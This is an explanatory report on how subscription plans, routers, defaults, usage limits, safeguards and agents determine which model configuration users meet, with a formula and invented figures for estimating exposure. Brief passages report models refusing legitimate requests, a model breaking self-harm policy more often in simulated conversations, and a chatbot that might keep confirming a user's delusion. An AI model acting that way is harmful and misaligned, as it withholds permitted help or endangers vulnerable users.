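# How AI capabilities reach users, and how access policies decide who meets which model behaviour

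## From a trained model to what a user meets

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, reach most people as part of a product. A company trains a model, builds an app around it and sets rules, called access policies, about who may use which model, how much, and for what. The most familiar access policies are plans, which are free or paid levels of service with their own models, features and limits. Other policies depend on a user's age, country or profession. These policies, together with software that users never see, determine which model answers each user.

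Models differ in how often they invent facts or refuse harmless requests, and a developer can test for both before release. Such tests measure a behaviour rate, the share of responses, conversations or users in which a behaviour occurs. They can't measure exposure, which is how many people meet the behaviour and how often, because that also depends on how the model reaches its users. OpenAI reported in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so even a behaviour that affects one user in 100,000 each week affects 10,000 people.

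### The path of one request

Suppose two people ask ChatGPT whether a common painkiller is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. They type the same words on the same day in late November 2026. One has a free account and the other pays for Plus, a mid-priced plan.

A user's ChatGPT plan determines which models they can use. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, customers on Plus and more expensive plans got GPT-6 Sol from 7 October, while free users and subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan, got GPT-6 Luna from 8 October. (In the preceding GPT-5.6 family, Luna was the smallest model, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026).) Schock (2026), in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*, reported that OpenAI had since given GPT-6.2 to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers but had set no date for Free and Go, so free users presumably still get GPT-6 Luna. Plus subscribers, unlike free users, therefore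 get a model that makes fewer errors than GPT-6 Sol on the kind of question where users had reported mistakes, does about as well on difficult medical questions, and refuses legitimate requests slightly more often.

OpenAI's tests from August 2026 give an idea of how much the models on free and paid plans can differ. Until then, GPT-5.5 had been available on every plan, according to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI then replaced the quick version, GPT-5.5 Instant, with GPT-5.6 Luna for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro users. On financial, medical and legal prompts, OpenAI found that responses with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with the old model and 68% less common with Sol. Luna therefore produced about a fifth more faulty answers than Sol. The gap was wider on other prompts, so what subscribers gain depends a good deal on what they ask. *GPT-5.6* (2026),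 OpenAI's system card (a developer's technical report on a model's testing), reports that Luna cut error rates by roughly 30% on two other sets of prompts and Sol by roughly 60%, which leaves Luna with about 1.75 times Sol's errors. On a benchmark of clinicians' questions, Sol scored 54.0 out of 100 and Luna 44.1.

The same person can also get different behaviour from two parts of one product. ChatGPT has an ordinary chat tab, a section called Work for longer tasks, and a coding tool called Codex. In August OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol only in the chat tab, while Work and Codex kept the July version. A subscriber who asked the painkiller question in both the chat tab and Work would have used two different models under one name. In September OpenAI also gave Go subscribers a smaller voice model than it gave Plus subscribers. Software developers mostly skip the app and use the API, the interface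 through which their own programs send requests to a model. A pharmacy's chatbot might run that way, with a model and settings that the pharmacy chose.

Within a product, most people get the default, which is the model and settings they have if they choose nothing. The Decoder observed that users had largely ignored ChatGPT's model switcher. Those who do choose can mainly set how long the model works on an answer. A reasoning model goes through intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more computing power. Plus subscribers can choose between two reasoning levels, Medium and High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, and need a more expensive plan for Extra High. Free users have a single Think button, which gives the small model more time.

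Software can also make this choice, using a router that picks which model answers each request or how much reasoning it uses. ChatGPT had a router when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. Users may not notice the choice. In ChatGPT Business, a plan for organisations, the app can add reasoning on its own while the menu still shows Instant, the quick setting, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*. The choice may change the answer considerably. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compared the company's 2025 models on real user requests. GPT-5 with reasoning made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses, compared with 11.6% for the GPT-5 model without reasoning.

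The provider places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's words. These tell the model about current products and encourage certain behaviour, such as factual and objective discussion. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic's updates to it do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on. If the two people in the example were using Claude and only one had web search on, the model would receive different instructions for each of their questions about painkillers.

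A safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that flags requests or answers judged risky, may then intervene. The painkiller question would probably pass, but a question about a pathogen might not. OpenAI runs real-time checks on GPT-5.6 and may refuse higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests or require additional checks, and it warns that these measures can affect legitimate requests. A flagged request may also lead to a fallback, an answer from a different and usually weaker model. Restrictions also depend on who is asking. OpenAI applies stricter limits on topics such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods to users it believes are under 18, partly through the model's training and partly through added protections around it. Vetted access, which companies call "trusted access", can give researchers a less restricted model after the provider has checked the identity and purpose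 of the person or organisation. OpenAI requires this approval from university laboratories that want its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind.

Providers also set usage limits, which cap the messages, tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) or computing a user gets in a given period. Past the cap, service stops, costs extra or moves to a smaller model. On the $200 version of the Pro plan, OpenAI automatically switches subscribers who exhaust their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at Medium reasoning, so the same person can ask the same question twice in a week and get answers from different models.

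Even with all of this held equal, two answers can differ because a language model ordinarily picks its words partly at random, so behaviour has to be stated as a rate. Access arrangements also affect what anyone can learn about an answer after it appears. Providers keep many exchanges on their servers for a time and can check them for problems. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their requests and answers.

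People use a model in a particular configuration, which is a combination of model version, reasoning level, standing instructions and safeguards. The name on the menu only roughly indicates which configuration they are using.

### Release, access and exposure

Research on these questions began with release, the decision to make a model available at all. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at publicised systems from 2018 to 2022 and replaced the usual contrast of "open" and "closed" with six levels.

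| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through an interface on the provider's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes with further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
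| Downloadable | The model itself, but not every component behind it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including training data | BLOOM, GPT-J |

Each step towards openness makes outside audits and research easier and misuse harder to control. A provider that hosts a model can monitor and limit its use, or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can no longer do any of this, and whoever runs it can remove the safety controls. Plans to release a model in stages can also fail. Stability AI began by hosting its image model Stable Diffusion and meant to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

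The gradient shows only coarsely which models users meet. It places every ChatGPT plan at the same level, "hosted", whether subscribers get the smallest model or the largest. Solaiman treated gating, the selection of who gets access, as a choice separate from the hosting method, but the six levels do not account for how much anyone can use a model or what it costs them.

Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) added a distinction between release, which makes a component available, and access, which is whether people can use it in practice. The paper breaks access down along three axes.

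Resourcing covers computing and money. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers and electricity, which most people could not afford. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, the option of further training, and eligibility by age or country. A chat window lets both well-meaning and malicious users work with a model without technical skill. It can also hide content filters, which give users a skewed impression of the underlying model, and the provider can replace that model without notice. Utility is whether the available capabilities are useful to a given person, which depends on the languages the model handles well, whether it accepts images, and how long a text it can take in. Llama 3.1 officially supported eight languages, and Vietnamese was not one of them, so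 a Vietnamese speaker with the necessary hardware might still have gained little from it.

Solaiman and colleagues concede that the axes overlap. They also argue that wider reach increases the number of people who benefit, the number who might do harm, and the burden on whoever has to monitor them. Their framework is a checklist that helps a developer or regulator notice barriers, but it offers no way to measure what happens once those barriers are removed.

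Access to Claude Fable 5 changed several times in the weeks after its release, so the launch date is not when most of its potential users first met its behaviour. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026. Days later the US government curbed exports and cut off users in other countries (Mehta, 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*). The model returned around the start of July, and Anthropic announced that from 8 July it would be available only to customers who paid by use. The company then extended free access several times. By 20 July, according to Sood (2026, *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*), it had included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans at about half the normal usage limits. Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to spend usage credits and received a one-time credit of $100. Anthropic attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high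 demand.

Exposure is a further step after access, because it depends on what a person asks. A person with full access to a model that gives dangerous advice about medicines may never ask about medicines, while someone else asks every day.

### Counting encounters

Call it an encounter when a user receives a response in which the behaviour in question occurs. The expected number of encounters in a week is then

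E = Σ over g [ N(g) × m(g) × Σ over c ( s(g,c) × r(g,c) ) ]

where:

- E is the expected number of encounters in the period;
- Σ means "add up", first over every configuration c and then over every user group g;
- N(g) is the number of users in group g, for example everyone on the free plan;
- m(g) is the average number of messages that each of them sends in the period;
- s(g,c) is the share of the group's messages that configuration c answers, so that the shares for each group add up to 1;
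- r(g,c) is the behaviour rate of configuration c on the messages it gets from group g, per message.

Access policies mostly work through N, m and s. Training and safeguards work through r.

In an invented example, a service has 95 million free users, who each send 10 messages a week to a small model, and 5 million paying users, who each send 50 messages a week to a large model. The small model shows some unwanted behaviour in 0.03% of its responses and the large one in 0.01%.

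| Invented figures, per week | Free | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 95 million | 5 million |
| Messages | 950 million | 250 million |
| Rate per message | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Encounters | 285,000 | 25,000 |
| Encounters per 1,000 users | 3 | 5 |

The free plan produces 92% of all encounters, mainly because so many people are on it. But a paying user meets the behaviour more often than a free user does (last row). The paid plan's model shows the behaviour at one third the rate, but paying users send five times as many messages.

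Now the company adds a router that sends 7% of free messages to the large model. The average rate for free users becomes 0.93 × 0.03% + 0.07 × 0.01%, or 0.0286%, and their encounters fall by less than 5%, from 285,000 to 271,700.

This calculation assumes that the router picks messages at random, but a real router would more likely pick hard ones. If the chosen messages are three times as likely as the average message to go wrong on either model, they cause 19,950 encounters on the large model instead of 59,850 on the small one. The free plan's total then falls to 245,100, a 14% drop from rerouting the same 7% of traffic. The rate r is indexed by group as well as configuration because how often a model fails also depends on who asks and what they ask.

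The hardest term to estimate is r, because few of the test scores developers publish are rates in this sense. OpenAI built its August safety tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, ran them without the safeguards used in production, and cautioned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such increase in online experiments with the new model and said it would investigate the disparity. Schock noted that GPT-6.2's factuality tests likewise do not show how often errors occur in everyday use. Using a test score as r can therefore make E too high or too low by a large factor.

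### Rates, encounters and people

Even an error rate from real traffic is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts claims or responses. On the ChatGPT traffic from 2025, OpenAI found that 12.7% of the factual claims made by o3, a reasoning model, were incorrect, slightly below the 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. This is probably partly because o3 said more, which gave each response more chances to include an incorrect claim. It made 7.7 correct claims per response, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o.

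The rate of a behaviour and the number of times users encounter it can also move in opposite directions when use changes. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users a model that made fewer factual errors and, a week later, unlimited text chats. Whether they met fewer errors in total depends on how much more they wrote. In the invented service, a better small model might lower the rate from 0.03% to 0.02% while the end of message limits doubles free use to 20 messages a week. Encounters would then rise by a third, from 285,000 to 380,000, even though the company could truthfully report that the model was one third safer.

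The number of people affected has to be calculated separately. If every message carries the same small, independent risk r, the chance that someone who sends m messages meets the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − r)^m. In one week of the original example, nearly every encounter involves a different person, so about 284,600 free users meet the behaviour. Over a year, the chance rises to 14% for a free user and 23% for a paying one, so on these assumptions a rate of three in ten thousand affects about 13.7 million free users.

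Real risks are seldom independent. A behaviour that appears mainly in long, emotional conversations will affect the same people repeatedly. Suppose 20,000 heavy users each encounter it ten times a week, for a total of 200,000 encounters. The developer then fixes the fault in long conversations but also opens the model to new users, 100,000 of whom encounter a milder form once each. Encounters have halved, but the number of people affected has grown fivefold. Which figure matters more depends on the harm. The total number of encounters is a fair measure for an error such as a wrong date in a history essay. But where harm builds up through repetition, as it might with a chatbot that keeps confirming a delusion, ten encounters for one person may be much worse than one encounter each for ten people.

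Use is uneven enough for this to matter. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages. A fault that appears mostly in answers to young adults' questions would therefore produce far more encounters than a headcount of users suggests. Uneven use also matters within a single plan. If a tenth of the free users in the invented service sent half of the group's messages, they would write 50 a week each and everyone else between five and six. The total would stay at 285,000 encounters, but a heavy user would meet the behaviour nine times as often as a light one, even before allowing for the longer and more personal conversations that heavy users may have.

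## How defaults, automatic model choice and built-in features spread capabilities

Use of AI capabilities is uneven partly because most people keep a product's default settings. For months before August 2025, ChatGPT users could select a reasoning model from a menu, but few did. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that could select one for them. Three days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who reposted the figures, took them as a sign that few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

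### How the GPT-5 router worked

The rise was larger on Plus (17 percentage points) than on the free plan (a little over 6). But the free plan's rise probably involved more people, since that required only about three times as many daily users as Plus. Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, put the number of free users at more than 700 million. They also wrote that over 99% of free users had yet to interact with a reasoning model, but Altman's figure does not show this. Even if fewer than 1% of users pick a reasoning model on any one day, different people may do so on different days, so the share who have ever tried one could be several times higher.

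Altman's numbers come from the first days of a heavily publicised release, when some people were presumably trying things out. OpenAI also replaced the models at the same time, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the router. Still, one would expect a jump of this size if the menu had been the main obstacle.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, ChatGPT used a router to send most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when people switched models by hand, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over, so even hard questions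 could go to a smaller model.

OpenAI disclosed little else. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the router's architecture as undisclosed. The choice of training signals matters because they can conflict. If someone gets tired of waiting and switches to the fast model, the router may learn to treat similar questions as easy, even if the slow answer would have been better. Measured correctness should have the opposite effect, but OpenAI's description doesn't include how much weight each signal gets.

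A router can also help the provider save or make money. Doug and colleagues pointed out that a mini model could answer a question such as why the sky is blue for close to the cost of a web search. They also expected OpenAI to have the router estimate a request's commercial value. In their example, ChatGPT might spend $50 of computing to find a user a drink-driving lawyer, because the referral would be worth far more. This was speculation, and although OpenAI did later support the free plan with advertising (OpenAI, *AI for self empowerment*, 2026), by then it had taken the router away from free users.

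### Complaints about automatic choice

Many users had assumed that GPT-5 was a single model. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they complained of losing control when they learned that the app was picking among several models, some of them weaker and cheaper, and that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Some users were also angry about losing older models they had grown attached to. Willison quoted one who relied on GPT-4o for roleplay and "emotional nuance", and had little use for a better coding model.

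Other complaints were about quality. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whose laboratory studies routing, told Goldman that the router might be sending parts of one query to different models and combining the results, which would explain subtle contradictions in the answers, but could not confirm this. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the router, so some users were probably reacting to a fixable malfunction. Jiaxuan You still thought routing was promising, but compared perfecting it to building Amazon's recommendation system, which takes years.

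The problem of hidden choices is harder to fix. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that the company's presentation of GPT-5 deliberately blurs what "the model" is, because the name also covers routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning options. This makes exposure harder to estimate. GPT-5 made major factual errors less than half as often with reasoning as without it, so an error rate for "GPT-5" means little unless one knows how often the router chose each mode. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, pointed out to Goldman that outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 used a router.

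OpenAI defended automatic model choice in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) by arguing that people shouldn't need to know which model suits their task. Altman had called the old menu a "very confusing mess". After the backlash, the company restored some control. According to The Decoder, it added Fast and Thinking modes next to the automatic one, which Altman expected most users to want, and let users see which model had answered by hovering over the Regenerate button. When OpenAI began testing the rerouting of sensitive conversations in September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that routing happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

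A user who suspects a switch can therefore often check, but most people have no reason to, and later versions of the app sometimes showed little sign of one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, if the quick setting passed a request to the reasoning model, the app might not show any trace of brief reasoning. OpenAI also says that on the Business plan, reasoning the app adds on its own can use up a subscriber's allowance. Defaults can hide a change of model too. In October 2026 OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers that some of them might see GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium reasoning in the default presets of Work, instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light.

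Whether a router chooses badly depends on what it is compared with. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a benchmark for routers, includes a router that picks models at random, which is a sensible baseline. For ChatGPT in 2025, the realistic alternative to a router was a default model that almost nobody changed. Even a router that sent only half of the questions needing reasoning to a reasoning model would have given free users more reasoning than they had been choosing for themselves.

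### How OpenAI withdrew the router

Free users had automatic reasoning for only four months. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed it from the Free and Go plans and made GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, the default. Users could still select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice", though few people had used that choice before.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives other reasons, drawing on reporting by WIRED. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The Decoder added that these models cost more to run. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved. These accounts are compatible, since people who dislike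 waiting would both prefer the standard chat and use the slower version less.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router for longer. By the time of GPT-5.5 they could turn it off, and in September 2026 OpenAI retired automatic switching from quick answers to reasoning on both plans, though it continued to switch models for safety. The router had fewer models to choose between by then, because a single model, at first GPT-5.6 Sol, had given both quick and reasoned answers on these plans since August 2026. The GPT-5 system card had announced a plan to merge the fast and reasoning models. OpenAI said it wanted a higher setting to feel like the same model taking more time.

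| From | Free and Go | Plus and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Router chooses by default | Router chooses by default |
| December 2025 | Fast model, unless the user selects Thinking | Router chooses by default; users can later turn it off |
| September 2026 | Small model answers quickly; pressing Think gives it more time | User sets the reasoning level |

Users must therefore choose again, though the controls are simpler than in early 2025. A free user who changes nothing now gets quick answers from GPT-6 Luna. If free users press "Think" roughly as rarely as they once opened the menu, most of the gain that Altman reported has been lost. But the default models have improved, so a quick answer in late 2026 may well be better than a reasoned one from 2025.

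Defaults also affect how soon a new model reaches people. OpenAI moved signed-out ChatGPT users to GPT-5 Instant only on 22 October 2025, eleven weeks after GPT-5 came out. When GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, free and Go users could use one of the new models, Terra, but only in Work and Codex, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). They stayed on the older default in ordinary chat. Plus subscribers likewise get the stronger GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex, but OpenAI reserves the chat version for more expensive plans. Free, Go and Plus users who only chat would therefore go without a model that their plan includes.

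### The capability overhang

Even people with the same plan and the same models use them very differently. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tried to measure the "capability overhang", OpenAI's term for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. Among Plus subscribers, the user at the 95th percentile, whom the company called a power user, used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. Per message, the ratio was almost three. If the same people led on both measures, they also sent about two and a half times as many messages.

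These ratios are based on OpenAI's counts of reasoning tokens, the tokens in which a reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps. The idea is that the model works longer on harder questions, so people who ask them accumulate more tokens.

This measures computing, which tracks the value of the answers only loosely. A person who selects long reasoning for a restaurant recommendation adds more tokens than one who gets a useful explanation of a lab result from a quick answer. Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same problem. In January 2026, when OpenAI published the study, Plus subscribers still had automatic switching, so part of the gap reflects how the router handled people's questions as well as what they chose.

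It's also unclear how much of a sevenfold gap is a problem. Heavy users of almost any product use it several times as much as the median customer, and a person who wants recipes and help with emails may not need more reasoning. OpenAI conceded that its proxy was imperfect but thought it understated the gap, because the comparison left out Pro subscribers and the API. OpenAI also reported that its average employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus user, but that ratio compares an average, which a few very heavy users can raise, with a median.

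The same study compared more than 70 countries and found that people in the leading ones used, on average, three times as much reasoning as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. This is probably in part a selection effect, as OpenAI acknowledged, because $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, and those who pay it there are likely to be unusually keen.

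OpenAI has an interest in the finding. The report ends with offers to governments, including school programmes, certification and cybersecurity services, under an initiative led by the former British finance minister George Osborne. In *AI for self empowerment*, OpenAI said that seven times the reasoning means seven times the computing, which it sells, and claimed that power users can produce more economically valuable work as a result. The usage data do not measure the value of work. The closest evidence in the report is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more advanced features reported saving more time. That correlation could equally arise because people with jobs better suited to AI use more features.

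More persuasively, the report found that among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, a plan for large organisations, 14% had never used reasoning, 12% had never used search and 19% had never used data analysis. Their employers had already paid for these features.

Experience may close some of the gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The doubling is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI counted every kind of task a person had ever tried, and that total can only go up. Sending more messages does increase people's encounters with model behaviour, even without a new release.

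The gap between companies has grown quickly. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranked business customers each month by output tokens per active user, a measure of how much text and code the models produced for each user. In January 2026, the top tenth, which OpenAI calls frontier firms, generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, those between the 45th and 55th percentiles. By June, they generated 8.3 times as many.

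Some gap was inevitable because OpenAI sorted the firms by the same quantity it then compared, and the top tenth in June may not be the same firms as in January. The growth is still real, and coding agents probably account for much of it. Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that business customers generated in Codex and ChatGPT in June, and agents write far more per task than a chatbot does. The gap is smaller when measured by the share of users who use a feature. Each week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used plugins, which connect the model to company data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms. But the 8.3-fold gap is the relevant one for a behaviour that occurs at a constant rate per token, which an employee at a frontier firm would encounter about eight times as often as one at a typical firm.

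OpenAI also found that six months after a company adopted ChatGPT, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives, although many surveys had reported more AI use among leaders. A company that judges its exposure by asking senior managers about their own habits may therefore misjudge it.

### AI inside products people already have

People can also get a new capability without opening a chatbot. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* tells the company's customers and investors that new capabilities have "a direct route to customers through products they already use", and counts 2.5 million businesses among its users. According to OpenAI, anyone with a ChatGPT account, including a free one, has been able to use ChatGPT in a Microsoft Word sidebar since September 2026, and could already do so in Excel and PowerPoint. People who pay for both ChatGPT and Slack, a workplace messaging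 service, have been able to use a ChatGPT app in Slack since October 2025.

Built-in versions don't always change when the main app does. In May 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default for all ChatGPT users. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026) said it was unclear when the ChatGPT feature in Apple Intelligence, the AI system on Apple's phones and computers, would follow. For a time, someone who asked the same question in the ChatGPT app and through the phone's assistant could have got answers from different generations of the model. Estimates of exposure need to treat each built-in version as a separate configuration with its own users.

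Whether people know they are using AI depends on how the feature reaches them. Users of the Word sidebar have to install an add-in and sign in to ChatGPT, so they almost certainly know, even if they don't know which model is answering. But AI can also affect people who aren't using it themselves. On Macs, ChatGPT can prepare and send messages through Apple's Messages app, by default after the user has approved the text and the recipients, and the recipients may assume the sender wrote every word. Another feature listens to meetings and writes summaries with follow-up tasks, so an error in a summary can affect colleagues who have never used ChatGPT. Counts of account holders don't include people affected only in these ways.

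### Agents

Agents are the newest capability to spread this way. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a company's files, whereas a chatbot returns an answer and stops. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, its general-purpose agent, on 9 July 2026 for Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers and extended it to Plus and Business within days. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Work and Codex together had 10 million weekly users less than two weeks after the launch. Most of them came from Codex, which had roughly 8 million by mid-July. The total is OpenAI's own estimate, and it does not measure how many tasks people delegated or how many kept using the agents after first trying them.

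About a billion people used ChatGPT each week that summer, and agents reached around 1% of them. OpenAI announced in October that the weekly total had grown to more than 1.2 billion, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (凤凰网, 2026).

In September OpenAI introduced dots, agents that needed less attention from users than its earlier ones. They run on GPT-6 Astra with their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. OpenAI first offered them to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans, excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and left dots off by default for Enterprise customers. For the first month, the dots' work did not count towards a subscriber's usage allowance. In late October, Pro users in the US began to get the option to text their dot from their phone's ordinary messaging app, and the dot could text them first.

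Google has a similar always-on assistant, Gemini Spark, which takes instructions through Gmail, according to The Next Web. It works through a service that a great many people already use.

ChatGPT's free users have so far received simpler versions of the same idea. OpenAI says that since August 2026 they have been able to keep up to three scheduled tasks, which ChatGPT runs at most once a day without a new request.

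With agents, defaults also determine how much the software may do without asking. In September 2026 OpenAI changed the permissions for new connections to ChatGPT's health feature so that they follow the user's general setting for plugins. The default, "Allow low-risk actions", lets ChatGPT use connected medical data without asking each time, though it still asks before sensitive steps such as emailing the data to someone. OpenAI justified the change by reporting that more than 70% of the feature's users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. Users who have kept the default and want ChatGPT to ask first on a new connection will now have to find the setting and change it.

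Comparing user numbers understates how much agents contribute to exposure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a billion people each send a chatbot 20 messages a week, while 10 million people each give an agent five tasks of 40 steps. The chatbot produces 20 billion responses and the agents take 2 billion steps, so agents have 1% as many users but 10% as many occasions for something to go wrong. A behaviour rate measured per message can't simply be applied to steps, because a mistake in one step can spoil later ones, or the agent may notice and correct it. The user often sees only the finished spreadsheet or the sent email, so some of what goes wrong along the way will never count as an encounter in the sense used so far, even where it affects somebody else.

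## Subscription plans and usage limits, and the behaviour each plan's users meet

A user's plan is the main factor in whether they can run an agent and for how long, which model answers their everyday questions, how long their conversations with it can be, and whether they see advertising.

### What the plans include

The table compares the free plans, the plans at about $20 a month, and the plans at $100 or more a month for ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini in early December 2026. The details come mostly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* and its other help pages, Anthropic's comparison of its plans, and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*. Anthropic's models, from least to most capable, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Google's are Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon.

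| Plan | Chat model | Reasoning and allowance | Length of conversation | Agents | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | GPT-6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Luna | Quick, with a Think button; unlimited text | About 12 pages of input | Limited Codex, scheduled tasks | In some countries |
| ChatGPT Plus, $20 | GPT-6.2 | Up to High | About 40 pages | Work, Codex, dots | No |
| ChatGPT Pro, $100 to $500 | GPT-6.2, GPT-6 Pro | Up to Extra High and Pro | About 250 pages | As Plus, with larger allowances | No |
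| Claude Free | Sonnet, Haiku | Small allowance | Up to 1 million tokens, depending on the model | None | None listed |
| Claude Pro, $20 | Also Opus; Fable at extra cost | Standard allowance | As Free | Claude Code, scheduled tasks, browsing in Chrome | None listed |
| Claude Max, $100, and Ultra, $200 | Also Fable | 5 or 10 times Pro's weekly allowance | As Free | As Pro | None listed |
| Gemini Free | Chosen automatically | Standard allowance | 32,000 tokens | Deep Research | None listed |
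| Google AI Pro, $20 | Neon | 4 times the free allowance | 1 million tokens | Also Tasks and browsing in Chrome, in some countries | None listed |
| Google AI Ultra, $100 or $200 | Carbon | 20 or 80 times the free allowance | 1 million tokens | As Pro, with higher limits | None listed |

OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about which model free users get. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Luna for October in its release notes, but its FAQ still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in early December. OpenAI opened dots to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026).

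The length of a conversation depends on the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, including everything said so far. Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?*, took the page counts for ChatGPT from OpenAI's price list in September. The Google figures date from the spring and may have changed. They also aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Google counts the whole window, equating a million tokens with 1,500 pages, while OpenAI counts only the room left for input. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a window of 27,000 tokens for the free plan but only about 12 pages of input, because system instructions, memories and the model's own reasoning share the space.

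As with ChatGPT, the model can differ between parts of one plan. Google AI Pro subscribers get Neon in the Gemini app but can use the stronger Carbon in Google Search's AI Mode.

Only 3% of US households were paying for AI for personal use, according to Bisaha's NPR report *A handful of American households pay for AI* (2026). PNC Bank's data show a similar share, about 2% of households, many of them with higher incomes, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. The share had risen roughly 155% in a year.

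The research firm Parks Associates found a much higher figure in the second quarter of 2026, when 22% of consumers in US households with internet access said they used a paid version of a generative AI tool. The survey asked about use, and some respondents had access through an employer, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Bundles probably make the answers even harder to interpret. In June, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Google had relabelled its $9.99 plan for two terabytes of storage as Google AI Plus, so people who had bought the plan for storage became AI subscribers.

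By either figure, far more people use the free plan's model than the best one. Where people with higher incomes are more likely to pay, the weaker model's faults also disproportionately affect poorer users.

Providers can move everyone on a plan to a different model without releasing anything new. TechRadar's *If you're on the free or Plus tiers for Google AI* reported that Google made such a change from 9 October 2026. Free users had been able to choose 3.5 Flash-Lite for the fastest answers, 3.6 Flash for general help or 3.1 Pro for advanced reasoning, but they kept only Flash-Lite. Subscribers to AI Plus, at $4.99 a month, lost 3.1 Pro but kept 3.6 Flash, and those on more expensive plans lost no models.

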